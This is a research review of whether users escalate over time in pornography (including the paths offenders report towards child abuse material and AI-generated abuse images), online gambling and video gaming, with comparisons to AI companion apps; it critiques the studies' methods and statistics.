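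The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, lists compulsive sexual behavior disorder as an impulse control disorder, but lists gambling and gaming disorders as addictive behaviors. The diagnosis requires a persistent failure to control sexual urges, typically over six months or more, that causes marked distress or impairment. Signs include neglecting health and responsibilities, repeatedly failing to cut back, and continuing despite harm or little satisfaction. The diagnosis does not require tolerance, so a person can have the disorder even if their use has never grown, and even a large change in tastes is not enough for a diagnosis.

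Supporters of the addiction model point to the reports of tolerance, craving and relapse, and to brain studies. Some would use a different ICD-11 category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". Critics reply that people also watch more, or watch different things, out of curiosity or to explore their sexuality. Withdrawal is the weakest part of the case for addiction. It was the mildest of the six symptoms that Blinka and colleagues scored, and some of the men doubted that it existed. They thought they felt bad without pornography because they had lost their way of coping with stress or boredom.

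People's moral views complicate all of these reports. In *Addiction or Transgression?*, the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues note evidence that moral incongruence, a conflict between what people believe about sexual behavior and what they do, can inflate their reports of problems with pornography. For example, a devout man who resolves never to watch pornography and then watches it twice a month may sincerely say that he "had to" watch more and more, because every lapse feels like a defeat. The ICD-11 allows for this by ruling out a diagnosis when the distress comes entirely from moral disapproval.

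Moral disapproval can't explain all the reports, however. Only seven of Blinka's 23 men were religious, and the four who felt a conflict with their faith brought it up only when the interviewer asked. Escalation can also cause moral conflict. Some of the people who wrote to Ince and colleagues were ashamed because of the kind of material they had moved on to.

### An index that does not measure change

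de Roos and Willkomm (2026), in *Crossing the Line*, tried to measure content escalation directly. They recruited 228 men aged 18 to 35 who watched pornography, mostly students, through a university and social media. For each of 20 categories, the men rated how often they watched it, from 0 (never) to 4 (all the time), and how arousing they found it, also from 0 to 4. De Roos and Willkomm combined the two answers:

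escalation score = frequency × (4 − arousal)

Scores run from 0 to 16. The reasoning is that repeated exposure dulls arousal, so a man who often watches something that hardly arouses him may have become desensitized.

Suppose a man called Piet has watched the same ordinary videos since he was sixteen. He watches them all the time (4) and finds them moderately arousing (2), so he scores 4 × (4 − 2) = 8. Another man, Daan, used to watch ordinary videos, but they stopped exciting him and over two years he moved to violent ones. He watches these often (3) and finds them very arousing (4), so he scores 3 × (4 − 4) = 0. He also scores 0 for ordinary videos because he no longer watches them. Daan has escalated as the content progression thesis predicts but gets the lowest possible score, while Piet gets a high score without having changed what he watches.

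The published averages show the same problem. The highest scores were for oral sex (3.16) and vaginal sex (2.78). Violent sex scored 1.20, and the categories involving minors scored below 0.2. De Roos and Willkomm argue that escalation was still disproportionate in the more extreme categories, given that far fewer men watched them. Men who never watch a category score 0 on it, so dividing each average by the share of men who had watched that category gives the average among its viewers. Oral sex still has the highest average, at 3.45, but violent sex is just below it at 3.39. The index seems to measure how much people watch things they don't especially enjoy. That may be a sign of habit, or of wanting without liking, but it is not a move from one kind of material to another.

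Men who scored higher on tolerance and on sexual sensation-seeking (a taste for new or risky sexual experiences) also had higher index scores for material about dominance and submission. But the index includes viewing frequency, so men who watch a lot will tend to score higher whether or not their tastes have changed.

The study's most alarming finding is that men with high scores on a cluster of niche categories, which included animated pornography, were more likely to have come across or searched for illegal material (correlations between 0.17 and 0.33). Only two men in the sample had searched for material depicting children, so the result for that behavior depends almost entirely on them. Watching material with minors also counted toward the niche score, so the correlation partly reflects overlap between the two measures. De Roos and Willkomm acknowledge that a one-time survey can't test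 escalation, and they call for longitudinal studies.

### From legal to illegal material

Seigfried-Spellar and Rogers (2013), in *Does Deviant Pornography Use Follow A Guttman-Like Progression?*, examined whether people move through types of pornography in a fixed order, so that anyone who has reached the third step has also taken the first two. They surveyed 630 American internet users, 80% of them women, and 33 reported using child abuse material. None had used only that. Of the 32 whom they classified by type, 30 had also used legal adult pornography. People who had used any illegal type had also started using adult pornography earlier, with 29% starting between the ages of 12 and 18, compared with 10% of those who used only legal material.

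This shows that people who use illegal material generally use legal material too, but not which they used first. Respondents reported how old they were when they first used each type, but the analysis compared only the ages at which they started using adult pornography. People who start early may also differ in other ways, such as stronger sexual interests or less supervision at home.

Some offenders do describe escalation in their own use. Wortley, Findlater and colleagues (2024), in *Accessing child sexual abuse material*, questioned 75 men who had voluntarily joined a treatment program. Most said they had not set out to find abuse material but had come across it by accident or become curious after viewing legal pornography. Their offending then generally became more serious, though it also varied with circumstances such as arguments at home, lost jobs and warning messages on websites.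 Of the 20 men interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, eight recalled growing bored with adult pornography before they looked for more extreme content.

The nine men in Stewart, Dixon and Tyler's *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026) had mostly followed a similar path, but some had first found abuse material by accident, and one had found it while searching for recordings of his own abuse as a child. Two had never searched for abuse material, although they described the same desensitization to legal pornography as the others. Both had committed other sexual offenses involving minors, so they aren't examples of harmless use, but their histories suggest that desensitization doesn't by itself lead people to seek out abuse material.

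All of these men were looking back on offenses they had to explain to therapists, and in many cases to courts and families. Blaming pornography may be easier than admitting a long-standing sexual interest in children, though that doesn't make their accounts false. The CSA Centre's *Key messages from research on child sexual abuse by adults* (2023), a British research summary, says that some people begin viewing abuse images without such an interest, often during periods of stress or loneliness, and calls legal pornography a common starting point. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works with offenders, also sees legal pornography as a significant factor for most of those who seek its help to stop. But in its *Time to talk about porn* (2024), one of its psychologists describes the wider link as "an ongoing debate".

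Surveys of people outside treatment suggest that first contact with child sexual abuse material often comes early and by chance. Napier, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Viewing Child Sexual Abuse Material for the First Time*, anonymously surveyed 5,512 adults in five countries. Of the 742 who had seen such material, 86% had first found it unintentionally and 71% had been under 18. Dieseth, Insoll and colleagues (2026), in *Early exposure to child sexual abuse material*, report that 65% of their respondents were first exposed before 18, and over a third at 13 or younger.

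These ages are hard to reconcile with gradual escalation over years of adult pornography use. But first seeing abuse material by accident is different from using it repeatedly, and escalation could begin after that first exposure, as the men in Wortley's study described. Participants in Napier's survey were also unusual, since 40% had viewed pornography involving animals, so the 13.5% who had seen abuse material is not a reliable estimate for the general population.

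### How much risk the 92% implies

People sometimes say that 92% of offenders began with legal pornography. Wortley and colleagues made a different claim, that most of the 75 men in their study had not set out to find abuse material. That group includes men who came across it by accident as well as men who became curious after viewing legal pornography.

Even if the 92% figure were correct, it would be a poor guide to an ordinary user's risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 men have deliberately viewed abuse material, and that 920 of those 1,000 started with legal pornography. The risk to a man who uses legal pornography depends on how many of the 100,000 use it, as the table shows.

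| Men who use legal pornography | Offenders among 100 legal users | Offenders among 100 other men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 11.5 |
| 80,000 | 1.15 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| 92,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The 92% figure could hold whether legal users are more than eleven times as likely to offend as other men or no more likely. A review by Miller and colleagues found that more than 80% of men have used pornography at some point, so the lower rows are probably closer to reality. In every row, at least 98 of every 100 legal users never offend.

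The absolute risk depends on the total number of offenders, which can't be worked out from the 92% either. If there were 10,000 offenders instead of 1,000, every risk in the table would be ten times as high, but the ratios would stay the same. Estimates of the number of offenders vary widely. In Seigfried-Spellar and Rogers's small sample, 12.5% of men reported using abuse material. Stewart and colleagues cite estimates that 7% to 11% of men report some form of online sexual offending against children, which includes more than viewing images.

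A high ratio wouldn't prove that legal pornography caused the offending, because men with strong or unusual sexual interests may be more likely both to use legal pornography and to offend. To estimate the effect of legal use, researchers would need to follow users and non-users who were similar at the start and compare how many in each group went on to offend.

### AI-generated abuse material as a possible gateway

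Generative AI could open a new route to escalation by letting people produce abuse images on request. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe two ways this might happen. First, people who have built up a tolerance to legal pornography might move on to synthetic abuse material because it is easy to get, adapts to their wishes and appears on loosely moderated services that blur the line between adult and illegal content. Second, people who are sexually interested in children but have held back for moral reasons or fear of the law might come to see synthetic images as a safe exception and gradually lose their inhibitions.

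The first route relies on the evidence about tolerance and offenders' pasts, so it has the same weaknesses. For the second, they cite a British survey in which 40% of adults either believed AI-generated abuse images were legal or were unsure. The survey supports the idea that some people may see these images as permissible, but it doesn't show that anyone has offended as a result. The most direct evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that tracks abuse images online. It found forum users discussing AI images as a deliberate way to draw non-offenders towards real abuse material. These discussions show what some offenders intend, but not whether the tactic works.

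Some philosophers have argued the opposite, that material made without any real child could serve as a substitute and prevent offenses. A few population studies have found lower rates of sexual offending where pornography became more available, but many other things changed at the same time. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a study in which people who used abuse material more often, or used more extreme material, were also more likely to seek contact with children. But people already inclined to seek contact may use more of this material, or more extreme material, so this doesn't settle the question either.

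Both arguments largely predate current image generators, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe research on AI-generated material as still emerging. Researchers could ask people in treatment whether they had used AI-generated material before or after other abuse images, then follow them to see whether those who had used it were more likely to reoffend.

The case for banning AI-generated sexual images of children doesn't depend on whether their use escalates. Some of the images depict real children, some widely used image models were trained on datasets that included abuse images, and investigators lose time working out whether a child in a picture exists and needs help.

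## Do gamblers raise their stakes over time?

In studies that tracked online gambling accounts, most gamblers kept their betting steady or reduced it, while a few per cent bet heavily and continued to. In American bank records, average gambling deposits rose for years.

The evidence on rising use is better for gambling than for pornography because online operators log the time, stake and result of every bet. Researchers can follow thousands of people without relying on memory, and because stakes are in money, they can easily compare a bet in the first week with one in the fiftieth. But like other usage logs, betting records cover only one company's service and don't show why anyone bet more.

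The reason gamblers raise their stakes matters for diagnosis. The DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, lists nine criteria for gambling disorder and requires four for a diagnosis. *Network analysis of DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder* (Lucas, Mora-Maltas and colleagues, 2024) quotes the criterion for tolerance, which applies to people who have to bet larger and larger sums "to achieve the desired excitement". This criterion combines a behavior, raising stakes, with a motive, recovering a fading thrill, and account records can show only the behavior. *Development of the Online Problem Gaming Behavior Index* shows that the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question screening test, combines the two in the same way. Someone who bets more to pay off debts can't accurately answer such a question.

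### New players on a lottery site

Challet-Bouju, Hardouin and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Early Gambling Behavior Using Indicators from Online Lottery Gambling Tracking Data*, studied 1,152 people who opened accounts with the French national lottery in 2015 and 2016. They divided each person's first six months into 15-day periods and grouped people whose betting followed similar patterns over that time. This method can identify a small group whose bets grow even when the average is flat.

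Players fell into seven groups by the amount of money they wagered, and wagers did not grow in any group. Three groups, about 40% of the players, started with medium or high wagers that fell to almost nothing. Wagers in the other four stayed level: 23% of players bet less than €2 a fortnight, 26% bet €4 to €12, 7% bet about €18, and 3% mostly bet €60 to €100.

About a tenth of the players did gamble on more days over time. They went from 2.4 days a fortnight to 4.6 after four months, then fell back to 3.3. This rise was a poor sign of gambling problems. When Challet-Bouju and colleagues used all their measures to sort players into five types, about half of this group (by calculation from the published figures) belonged to a type that the lottery's own risk tool mostly rated as low-risk. Less than a quarter belonged to the type with the clearest signs of a problem.

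That last type made up 4.8% of all players. Its members lost an average of €542 in six months, compared with €37 in the largest type, and it was the only type in which anyone used self-exclusion (barring oneself from a site for a set period). Nearly two-thirds of them bet high or very high amounts that stayed level throughout. This fits the idea that heavy users differ from the start better than it fits escalation. However, some of these players may have increased their betting elsewhere before they opened their accounts.

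### Online sports bettors

Studies of sports betting have larger groups and longer records. Researchers at the Division on Addiction, a research group in Massachusetts, have studied records from bwin, a European betting site, for two decades. The company was the main funder of their first study, published in 2007, which followed people who joined the site in February 2005. The typical customer placed about 2.5 bets of €4 every fourth day and stopped after about four months. People who bet on matches in progress placed slightly more bets on each betting day but typically stopped after six weeks.

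Nelson, Edson and colleagues (2021), in *Changes to the playing field*, repeated the analysis with 32,262 people who joined in February 2015. Over eight months the typical customer placed 15 bets of about €6 and lost €25. The typical stake was higher than in 2005, but the two studies followed different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone raised their stakes.

Both groups included a few customers who bet far more than the others, about 1% in 2005 and 2% in 2015. In 2015, these customers also placed more of their bets during matches. *Overtime* (Nelson, Louderback and colleagues, 2024) followed the 2015 customers for two years. Those who had placed the most bets or lost the most money in the first eight months were more likely than others to still be betting in months 9 to 24. Customers who bet more often or raised their average stake during those eight months were also more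 likely to exclude themselves, even after controlling for how heavily they bet. So a minority of bettors do escalate, and escalation is a warning sign separate from heavy betting.

Self-exclusion is an imperfect measure of harm, though. *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) examined 7,732 customers of another site, Unibet, who had excluded themselves for six months. Almost a fifth had gambled there for less than a day, and half had held an account for less than a week. Some may have had problems that began on other sites, but others may just have wanted to close an account.

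Heavy betting doesn't always last. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* used seven years of account records and found that the heaviest players who had not excluded themselves also cut down. Some of that drop is expected, because researchers who select people for unusually heavy play often catch them at a temporary peak.

### American bank records

Bank records from the United States, by contrast, suggest that bettors deposit more over time. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, tracked the transactions of about 230,000 households as states legalized online sports betting between 2018 and 2023. About 8% of the households placed bets. Four-fifths of first-time bettors deposited again, and after twelve quarters, bettors were depositing around eight times as much per quarter as at first. Baker and colleagues conclude that most bettors significantly increase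 their deposits, and attribute the growth to learning, advertising, changing social norms and, in some cases, addiction.

However, the average can't show how many people increased their deposits. Suppose 100 bettors each deposit $10 in their first quarter. Three years later, 45 have stopped, 45 still deposit $10, and ten deposit $755. The average across all 100 is now $80, eight times the original, although nine in ten deposit the same or less. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but it is very uneven. The top third of bettors deposited an average of $299 a quarter, and the bottom third $1.39.

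Deposits also overstate spending when people withdraw their winnings and pay them in again. Early on, betting companies offered free bets and matched deposits, so people could bet more than they paid in, which makes their later deposits look larger by comparison. Even so, an eightfold rise is too large to dismiss. The findings on typical European customers and on American deposits can both be correct, since most people may lose interest while a minority supplies a growing share of the money.

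### Why diagnosed gamblers bet more

Tolerance looks more important among people in treatment. Lucas and colleagues analyzed the symptoms of 4,203 patients with gambling disorder at a Spanish hospital, using the same kind of network analysis that Ince and colleagues applied to pornography. Restlessness or irritability when trying to stop had the strongest connections to the other symptoms. Tolerance came second among the 3,836 men, and chasing losses came second among the 367 women.

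Yet patients reported tolerance less often than any other symptom. About 63% had it, while about 95% lied about their gambling. Tolerance's central position in the network means that patients who report it tend to report other symptoms too. The researchers assessed each patient only once, so they couldn't tell whether tolerance came first. They also point out that patients may bet more because of debts or mistaken beliefs about gambling.

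For *Withdrawal and tolerance phenomenon in problem gambling* (2008), the Australian researchers Blaszczynski, Walker and Sharpe recruited 63 people, 38 of them gamblers, from gambling and alcohol treatment services. Of the 29 gamblers who answered a question based on the tolerance criterion, 19 said they needed larger bets to reach the excitement they wanted. But when asked why they had raised their bets, about 70% said they hoped for bigger wins or a change of luck. Only seven of the 38 gamblers said they did it for pure excitement or to keep their "buzz".

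Blaszczynski and colleagues concluded that the diagnostic question mostly measures beliefs about winning. Many gamblers think a run of losses makes a win more likely, although the odds on a fair machine don't change. Others owe so much that only a large win would clear the debt. Both groups raise their stakes without any loss of excitement.

The sample was tiny, and the researchers don't know how many people declined to take part. Gamblers may also misjudge their own motives, or prefer to describe a plan for winning. The team had planned a more direct test, in which ordinary gamblers would record their bets and excitement every ten minutes, but only three people responded. Still, many of the 19 who said yes to the tolerance question gave another reason when asked, so such answers can't be taken at face value.

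### Chasing losses

Loss chasing means continuing or increasing one's gambling to win back lost money. The DSM-5 criterion describes someone who returns another day to get even, but people also chase losses within a session, and their stakes can rise quickly. Suppose a man bets €10 on a coin toss and doubles his stake after each loss, so that a single win will recover everything. After five losses he is down €310, and his next stake is €320, 32 times the first.

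Researchers can't tell from account records whether someone is trying to win back losses, so they look at what people do after a loss. Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *Winning and losing in online gambling*, analyzed more than ten million rounds of an online dice game played by over 2,500 people. They expected people chasing losses to be less likely to stop after a loss than after a win, to raise their stakes more, and to play faster. Players did play faster after losses, but they were more likely to stop after a loss than after a win, and they raised their stakes after wins. This pattern held for both light and heavy gamblers, although wins and losses affected heavy gamblers' speed less.

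Chen and colleagues suggest that the faster play may reflect an urge to continue, but frustration could also cause it. An average over so many rounds may also hide a few severe episodes. *Loss-Chasing, Alexithymia, and Impulsivity in a Gambling Task* describes a laboratory game in which players were certain to lose all their money if they kept playing long enough, and 70 of the 203 players lost everything.

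On the French lottery site, Challet-Bouju and colleagues counted a chasing episode when someone deposited money at least three times within 12 hours, or less than an hour after a bet. Frequent chasing appeared only among the 4.8% of players with the clearest signs of a gambling problem, and about 39% of that group chased frequently. Their chasing started at five episodes a fortnight, halved by the third month and then rose part of the way back.

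Edson, Louderback and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers*, compared each bet with the one before, because sessions are hard to define on a site that never closes. Using records from about 36,000 bwin customers, they looked at whether people raised their stake, chose longer odds or bet again sooner after a losing bet. Each of these, taken separately, predicted losses that grew from month to month. But chasing generally did not predict the percentage change in a customer's losses the following month, and the results were weaker for a second group who played daily fantasy sports, in which people pay to enter contests with teams of real athletes.

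In *Investigating the impact of loss accumulation periods on the predictive relationship*, Edson, Tom and LaPlante (2026) found that gamblers' reactions to a whole day's losses predicted later trouble better than their reactions to the last bet or to a week's or month's losses. Chasing is therefore a useful warning sign when researchers measure it well, but it doesn't account for every rise in stakes.

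### Speed and constant availability

Fast games give people less time to think between a loss and the next bet. On the French lottery site, scratch cards and instant draws made up 78% of play among the 4.8% of players with the clearest signs of a problem, compared with 21% among the largest group of players. Sports betting also varies in speed. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* explains that people who bet before a match may wait hours or days for the result, while those who bet during it can wager on which side will take the next corner kick.

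People who bet during matches gamble more in general. *The Relationship Between In-Play Betting and Gambling Problems in an Australian Context* surveyed 500 sports bettors and found that 36% of those who bet during matches gambled at least daily, compared with 13% of the others. In the past four weeks, the in-play bettors had also taken part in an average of 4.2 of the survey's six other forms of gambling, compared with 2.6 for the others. This difference, 0.84 standard deviations, is usually considered large. But Australia prohibits online betting during matches, so those who do it anyway were probably already keener gamblers. Neither this survey nor the lottery data can show that faster products make the same person gamble more.

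The evidence on availability is stronger because American states legalized online betting at different times. Baker and colleagues compared households before and after legalization with households in states where online betting was still illegal. Legalization raised betting deposits by about $25 per household per quarter, or roughly $179 for each household that took up betting. Net investment in shares and similar assets fell by about 14%. Among households with little financial slack, credit card balances rose by $368 relative to other households.

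Online access may matter more than legality alone. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets* summarizes a 2026 study by Ozer, Greenwood and Gopal in which calls to a national gambling helpline rose by about 23% after states legalized online betting, while legalizing physical betting shops made almost no difference. Betting advertisements often include a helpline number, which may account for some of the extra calls.

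The pandemic tested what happens when a gambling product is taken away, because it stopped most sport in the spring of 2020. If regular bettors had built up a general need to gamble, many should have moved to other games. *Gambling Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic Among Online Casino Gamblers* reports that sports bettors at one European operator wagered less on sport, and that a smaller share of them played casino games than before. In a Swedish survey, *Changes in Gambling Behavior during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, only 4% of gamblers said they had turned more to online casinos because there was less sport to bet on, but 64% of those people were problem gamblers. Most people seem to gamble less when their usual product disappears, and the few who look for a substitute are largely people who already have gambling problems.

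### How unevenly spending and harm fall

A small share of customers accounts for much of the spending. On the French lottery site, the 4.8% with the clearest signs of a gambling problem made about 30% of all deposits, calculated from the published averages. In the American bank data, the top third of bettors made about 98% of deposits. An operator can therefore lose most of its casual customers and still earn more, so total revenue is a poor guide to what the typical customer does.

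Harm depends on what people can afford as well as how much they spend, so the heaviest spenders are not always the worst harmed. In the bwin data, the customers who lost or wagered the most were more likely than others to exclude themselves. American households with low savings increased their betting by about half as many dollars as households with high savings, but the share of their income they spent on betting was about a third larger. A system that used a fixed spending threshold to detect gamblers at risk would miss many of these low-savings households.

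### Products without stakes or losses

Loss chasing has no close counterpart in a companion with a flat monthly fee. A user can regenerate a disappointing reply, but the reply cost nothing extra, so there is no loss to recover. Companions that charge for each message or image are somewhat closer to gambling because a disappointing result costs money, but a better result doesn't win that money back.

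Time spent with a companion also has less room to grow than a gambler's stakes. The man who doubled his bets reached 32 times his original stake within six tosses, whereas someone who already talks to a companion for two hours a day can increase that at most twelvefold. In Blaszczynski and colleagues' study, 25 of 28 gamblers said financial trouble had helped them recognize that they had a problem. Someone who neglects sleep or friends for a cheap chatbot doesn't get that warning.

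Other lessons from gambling don't depend on stakes. Companions, like betting apps, are available at any hour, and average use can rise while most people use them less. Company records could show whether a user's hours had risen above their own early level. Among sports bettors, a similar comparison added information beyond how heavily they bet. But replacing "money" with "time" in the tolerance criterion would keep its main flaw, because people may talk to a companion for longer for reasons other than tolerance, such as being lonelier, being awake at night or enjoying it more.

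## Do video game players need ever more play?

Most players probably don't need ever more play, but the direct evidence is limited because few researchers have tracked the same people's hours over years. Researchers have more often tracked problematic gaming, and in most recent studies, fewer than half of the young people who had it at the first survey still had it at a later one.

Video games are a closer comparison for AI companions than betting is, because they mostly take time rather than money, many are social, and their makers keep adding to them.

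### The dispute over tolerance

The two main diagnostic manuals treat tolerance in gaming differently. In 2013 the DSM-5 listed internet gaming disorder as a condition that needed more study and proposed nine criteria, of which a person must meet five within twelve months. One criterion is tolerance, which *Gaming Disorder* explains as needing to play longer and longer to feel satisfied. The ICD-11 instead requires loss of control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over the rest of life, and, in the wording that *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* quotes, "continuation or escalation" of gaming despite serious consequences. Growing use can therefore count towards the ICD-11 diagnosis but, as with compulsive sexual behavior disorder, it isn't required.

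*Altered reward processing in pathological computer gamers* argues for including tolerance on the grounds that excessive players habituate. It cites a study by Batthyány and colleagues in which students who met the criteria for gaming disorder reported a steeper rise in playing time. But people are poor judges of how long they play. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which each extra hour Nintendo logged corresponded to only about 30 extra minutes in players' estimates.

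Critics reply that tolerance isn't essential even to drug addiction. *A critical review of “Internet addiction” criteria with suggestions for the future* points out that the Compulsive Internet Use Scale, a widely used questionnaire, has no tolerance question because researchers found little evidence of tolerance when they tested it.

Time may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Generalised Versus Specific Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems*, the "dose" that players increase includes skill, progress through the game and standing among other players, some of which a question about hours would miss. But needing more of a challenge to feel satisfied isn't necessarily a symptom of addiction, since a pianist who moves on to harder pieces needs that too.

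*Game Addiction Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample* separates four criteria that most researchers accept from five that they dispute. The accepted ones are failed attempts to cut back, loss of other interests, continuing despite problems, and endangering a relationship, job or education. The disputed ones are preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, lying about gaming, and gaming to escape a bad mood. Since meeting any five criteria is enough, a questionnaire that only counts answers could classify someone as disordered who had not lost control of their gaming or suffered any of the listed harms.

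### What a yes to "more time" can mean

One common test for internet addiction is whether people need "increasing amounts of time in order to achieve satisfaction". Li, O'Brien and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students*, put this question to 27 students who spent more than 25 hours a week online for leisure and reported that this had caused them problems. Only about half answered yes, so the question missed many students who already had problems.

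Asking players whether they need more time to feel satisfied also catches people whose play is not a problem. Tom, an invented player, used to spend an hour most evenings on an online game. Then his team of friends reached missions that take three hours, and now an hour feels unfinished. He can truthfully say that he needs more time to feel satisfied, though he sleeps well and stops playing before exams. A student who is failing her course because nothing but the game satisfies her would give the same answer.

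Because most players have no disorder, people like Tom can easily outnumber people like her. For example, if 30 of 1,000 players had a gaming problem, and 60% of them said yes compared with 10% of the other 970, then 18 people with a problem and 97 people without one would say yes. Only about one in six of those who said yes would have a problem, even though people with a problem would be six times as likely to say yes.

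### How often gaming problems last

Busch, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,358 German adolescents between 2019 and 2024 for *Epidemiology of adolescent gaming disorder*, using a questionnaire based on the ICD-11. The share with gaming disorder rose from 2.9% in 2019 to 6.5% in 2023, then fell to 3.9%. These figures alone don't show whether individual adolescents got steadily worse.

The group of adolescents with the disorder kept changing. Of those who had it in 2019, 36% still had it at the next survey, and only 23% of cases persisted between the last two surveys. Between 1.7% and 3.9% of unaffected adolescents developed it from one survey to the next. At rates from the middle of the study (31% persistence and 3.9% new cases), a group of 1,000 adolescents with 60 cases would have 19 of the same cases at the next survey and 37 new ones, so two-thirds of the cases would be new.

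Adolescents in this study who played for more hours were more likely to develop the disorder and to keep it, as were those under more stress. But the persistence rates are based on small numbers, probably between 20 and 45 affected adolescents for each pair of surveys.

Geudens, Bradt and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents*, found even less persistence. In each of three years, they surveyed about 1,800 Belgian pupils who played games. Between 1.5% and 1.9% had problematic gaming each year, and none of the pupils who took part in all three surveys had it throughout. This is a weak test of persistence because there were only about 30 cases a year. Some pupils with lasting problems may also have dropped out of the study, and those who stayed were more often in academic schools than the original sample.

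Other studies have found more persistence. In *A longitudinal study of the individual‐ and group‐level problematic gaming*, 46% of 360 Swedish adolescents with problematic gaming still had it at the second survey, and 11% of the other 1,132 had developed it. The study defined problematic gaming broadly enough to include 24% of the adolescents at the start. *Mental health predictors of Internet gaming disorder* reports 36% persistence among Mexican university students over one to three years. It also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, whose rates ranged from 24% to 84%, with a pooled estimate of 50%. A newer meta-analysis, cited by Busch and colleagues, found 43% to 45% persistence among adolescents after a year.

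Players who fall below the threshold for addiction have not necessarily recovered. *A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* found that 35% of "addicted" Norwegian adolescents were still in that category two years later, while another 53% had only moved down to "problem gaming", which is also associated with emotional and health complaints. That leaves about one in eight who had left both categories. Some of the apparent recoveries in other studies are probably also small changes around a cutoff.

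Symptoms of gaming disorder grow most clearly among younger children. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Internet Gaming Disorder in Early Adolescents*, followed 316 Chinese pupils from the sixth grade and measured their symptoms four times in three years. Symptoms rose, but at a slowing rate. Among 1,032 Chinese high-school students, Yang, Wang and Ramos (2026), in *Longitudinal associations between perceived benefits and costs of internet gaming*, found gaming disorder in 14.8% at the start and 13.9% a year later. These results look more like a rise in early adolescence that levels off than the continued growth over years of play that we should see if tolerance drove symptoms.

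Existing mental health problems may partly explain who develops gaming disorder. In the Mexican research, students who already had a mental disorder were more than twice as likely to develop gaming disorder later. *Internet Gaming Disorder Does Not Predict Mood, Anxiety or Substance Use Disorders* followed 1,741 first-year students for a year and found that gaming disorder did not predict new disorders after accounting for those students had at entry. Other longitudinal studies have found otherwise, so troubled people turning to games is probably part of the explanation but may not be all of it.

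### Logged hours and well-being

A group led from the Oxford Internet Institute persuaded game companies to share their records so that it would not have to rely on players' memories. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) reported that people who played two popular games for longer felt slightly better on average. The study compared different people, and happier people may have had more time to play.

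The group's next study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), was much larger. The researchers surveyed 38,935 adult players three times, two weeks apart, and combined the answers with six weeks of play records from seven publishers. They tested whether a player who had played more than usual in one fortnight felt better or worse than usual in the next. This controls for lasting differences between people, but not for temporary influences such as a holiday.

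An extra hour of play per day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point mood scale (plausible range −0.09 to 0.16) and a fall of 0.04 points on an 11-point life satisfaction scale (−0.15 to 0.09). Vuorre and colleagues estimated that people would notice a mood change of about 0.26 points. Using the central estimate, a typical player would have to add about ten hours a day to feel a difference. At the harmful end of the mood range, about three extra hours would be enough, and some heavy players could add that many.

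The reasons for playing mattered slightly more than the hours played. Players tended to feel a little better after enjoying a game for its own sake more than usual, and a little worse after feeling pressured to play, although the second result was less certain.

We can learn little from these results about the people clinicians worry about most. At most 3% of the invited players took part, and those who dropped out were less satisfied with their lives than those who stayed. The researchers excluded sessions longer than ten hours as possible logging errors, and a few of those may have been real binges. A typical player's average varied by only about half an hour, so the study can't show what happens when someone's play triples.

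The records show no rise in use either, as average play fell slightly over the six weeks. Vuorre and colleagues attribute the fall to dropout, but the people who left had played less than those who stayed, so their leaving should have raised the average. A likelier reason is that publishers invited people who had played recently, and some of them were already losing interest.

Ballou and colleagues then studied 703 American adults, using records of about 140,000 hours of play across 150 Nintendo games. They found no link between well-being and play over any period from the past hour to the past year, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. More than half the sample had not played a Nintendo-published game in the previous two weeks, so the study mostly describes casual players. Well-being did vary with whether people thought gaming supported or interfered with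 their work, relationships and routines. Unhappy people may judge their gaming more harshly, so this link could run in either direction.

Rule-makers have still focused on hours, most strictly in China, where people under 18 may play for only three hours a week. Answering the more basic question of whether individuals' hours keep growing requires longer records. Ballou, Földes and colleagues have released play data from Nintendo, Steam and Xbox for about 2,000 people in *Open Play*, which should make that easier to test.

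### Do loot boxes lead to gambling?

A loot box is a package of random items that players earn or buy inside a game. Since buyers pay without knowing what they will get, many researchers have asked whether loot boxes prepare young people for gambling. That would be escalation from one product to another.

Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future?*, surveyed 415 young adults who played games but did not gamble, and 221 who did both, then surveyed them again six months later. Non-gamblers who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling. Spending on items that players choose directly did not predict gambling, which suggests that having money and being willing to spend it don't fully explain the link.

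Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) ran a much smaller replication, *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, with young adults in British Columbia. They discarded 60% of the responses, some of which probably came from bots. Only 54 non-gamblers returned after six months, and seven of them had started gambling. In the standard analysis, loot box spending did not significantly predict who started, although it did predict how much people later spent on gambling. In a second analysis, which used the first study's results as its starting assumption, each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 27% higher odds of starting to gamble. This is a reasonable way to combine the studies, but the 27% figure depends partly on the first study's results, so it does not independently confirm them.

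Some of the seven may have been returning to gambling rather than starting for the first time. The researchers asked whether people currently gambled, and 35 of the 83 non-gamblers at the beginning had gambled before.

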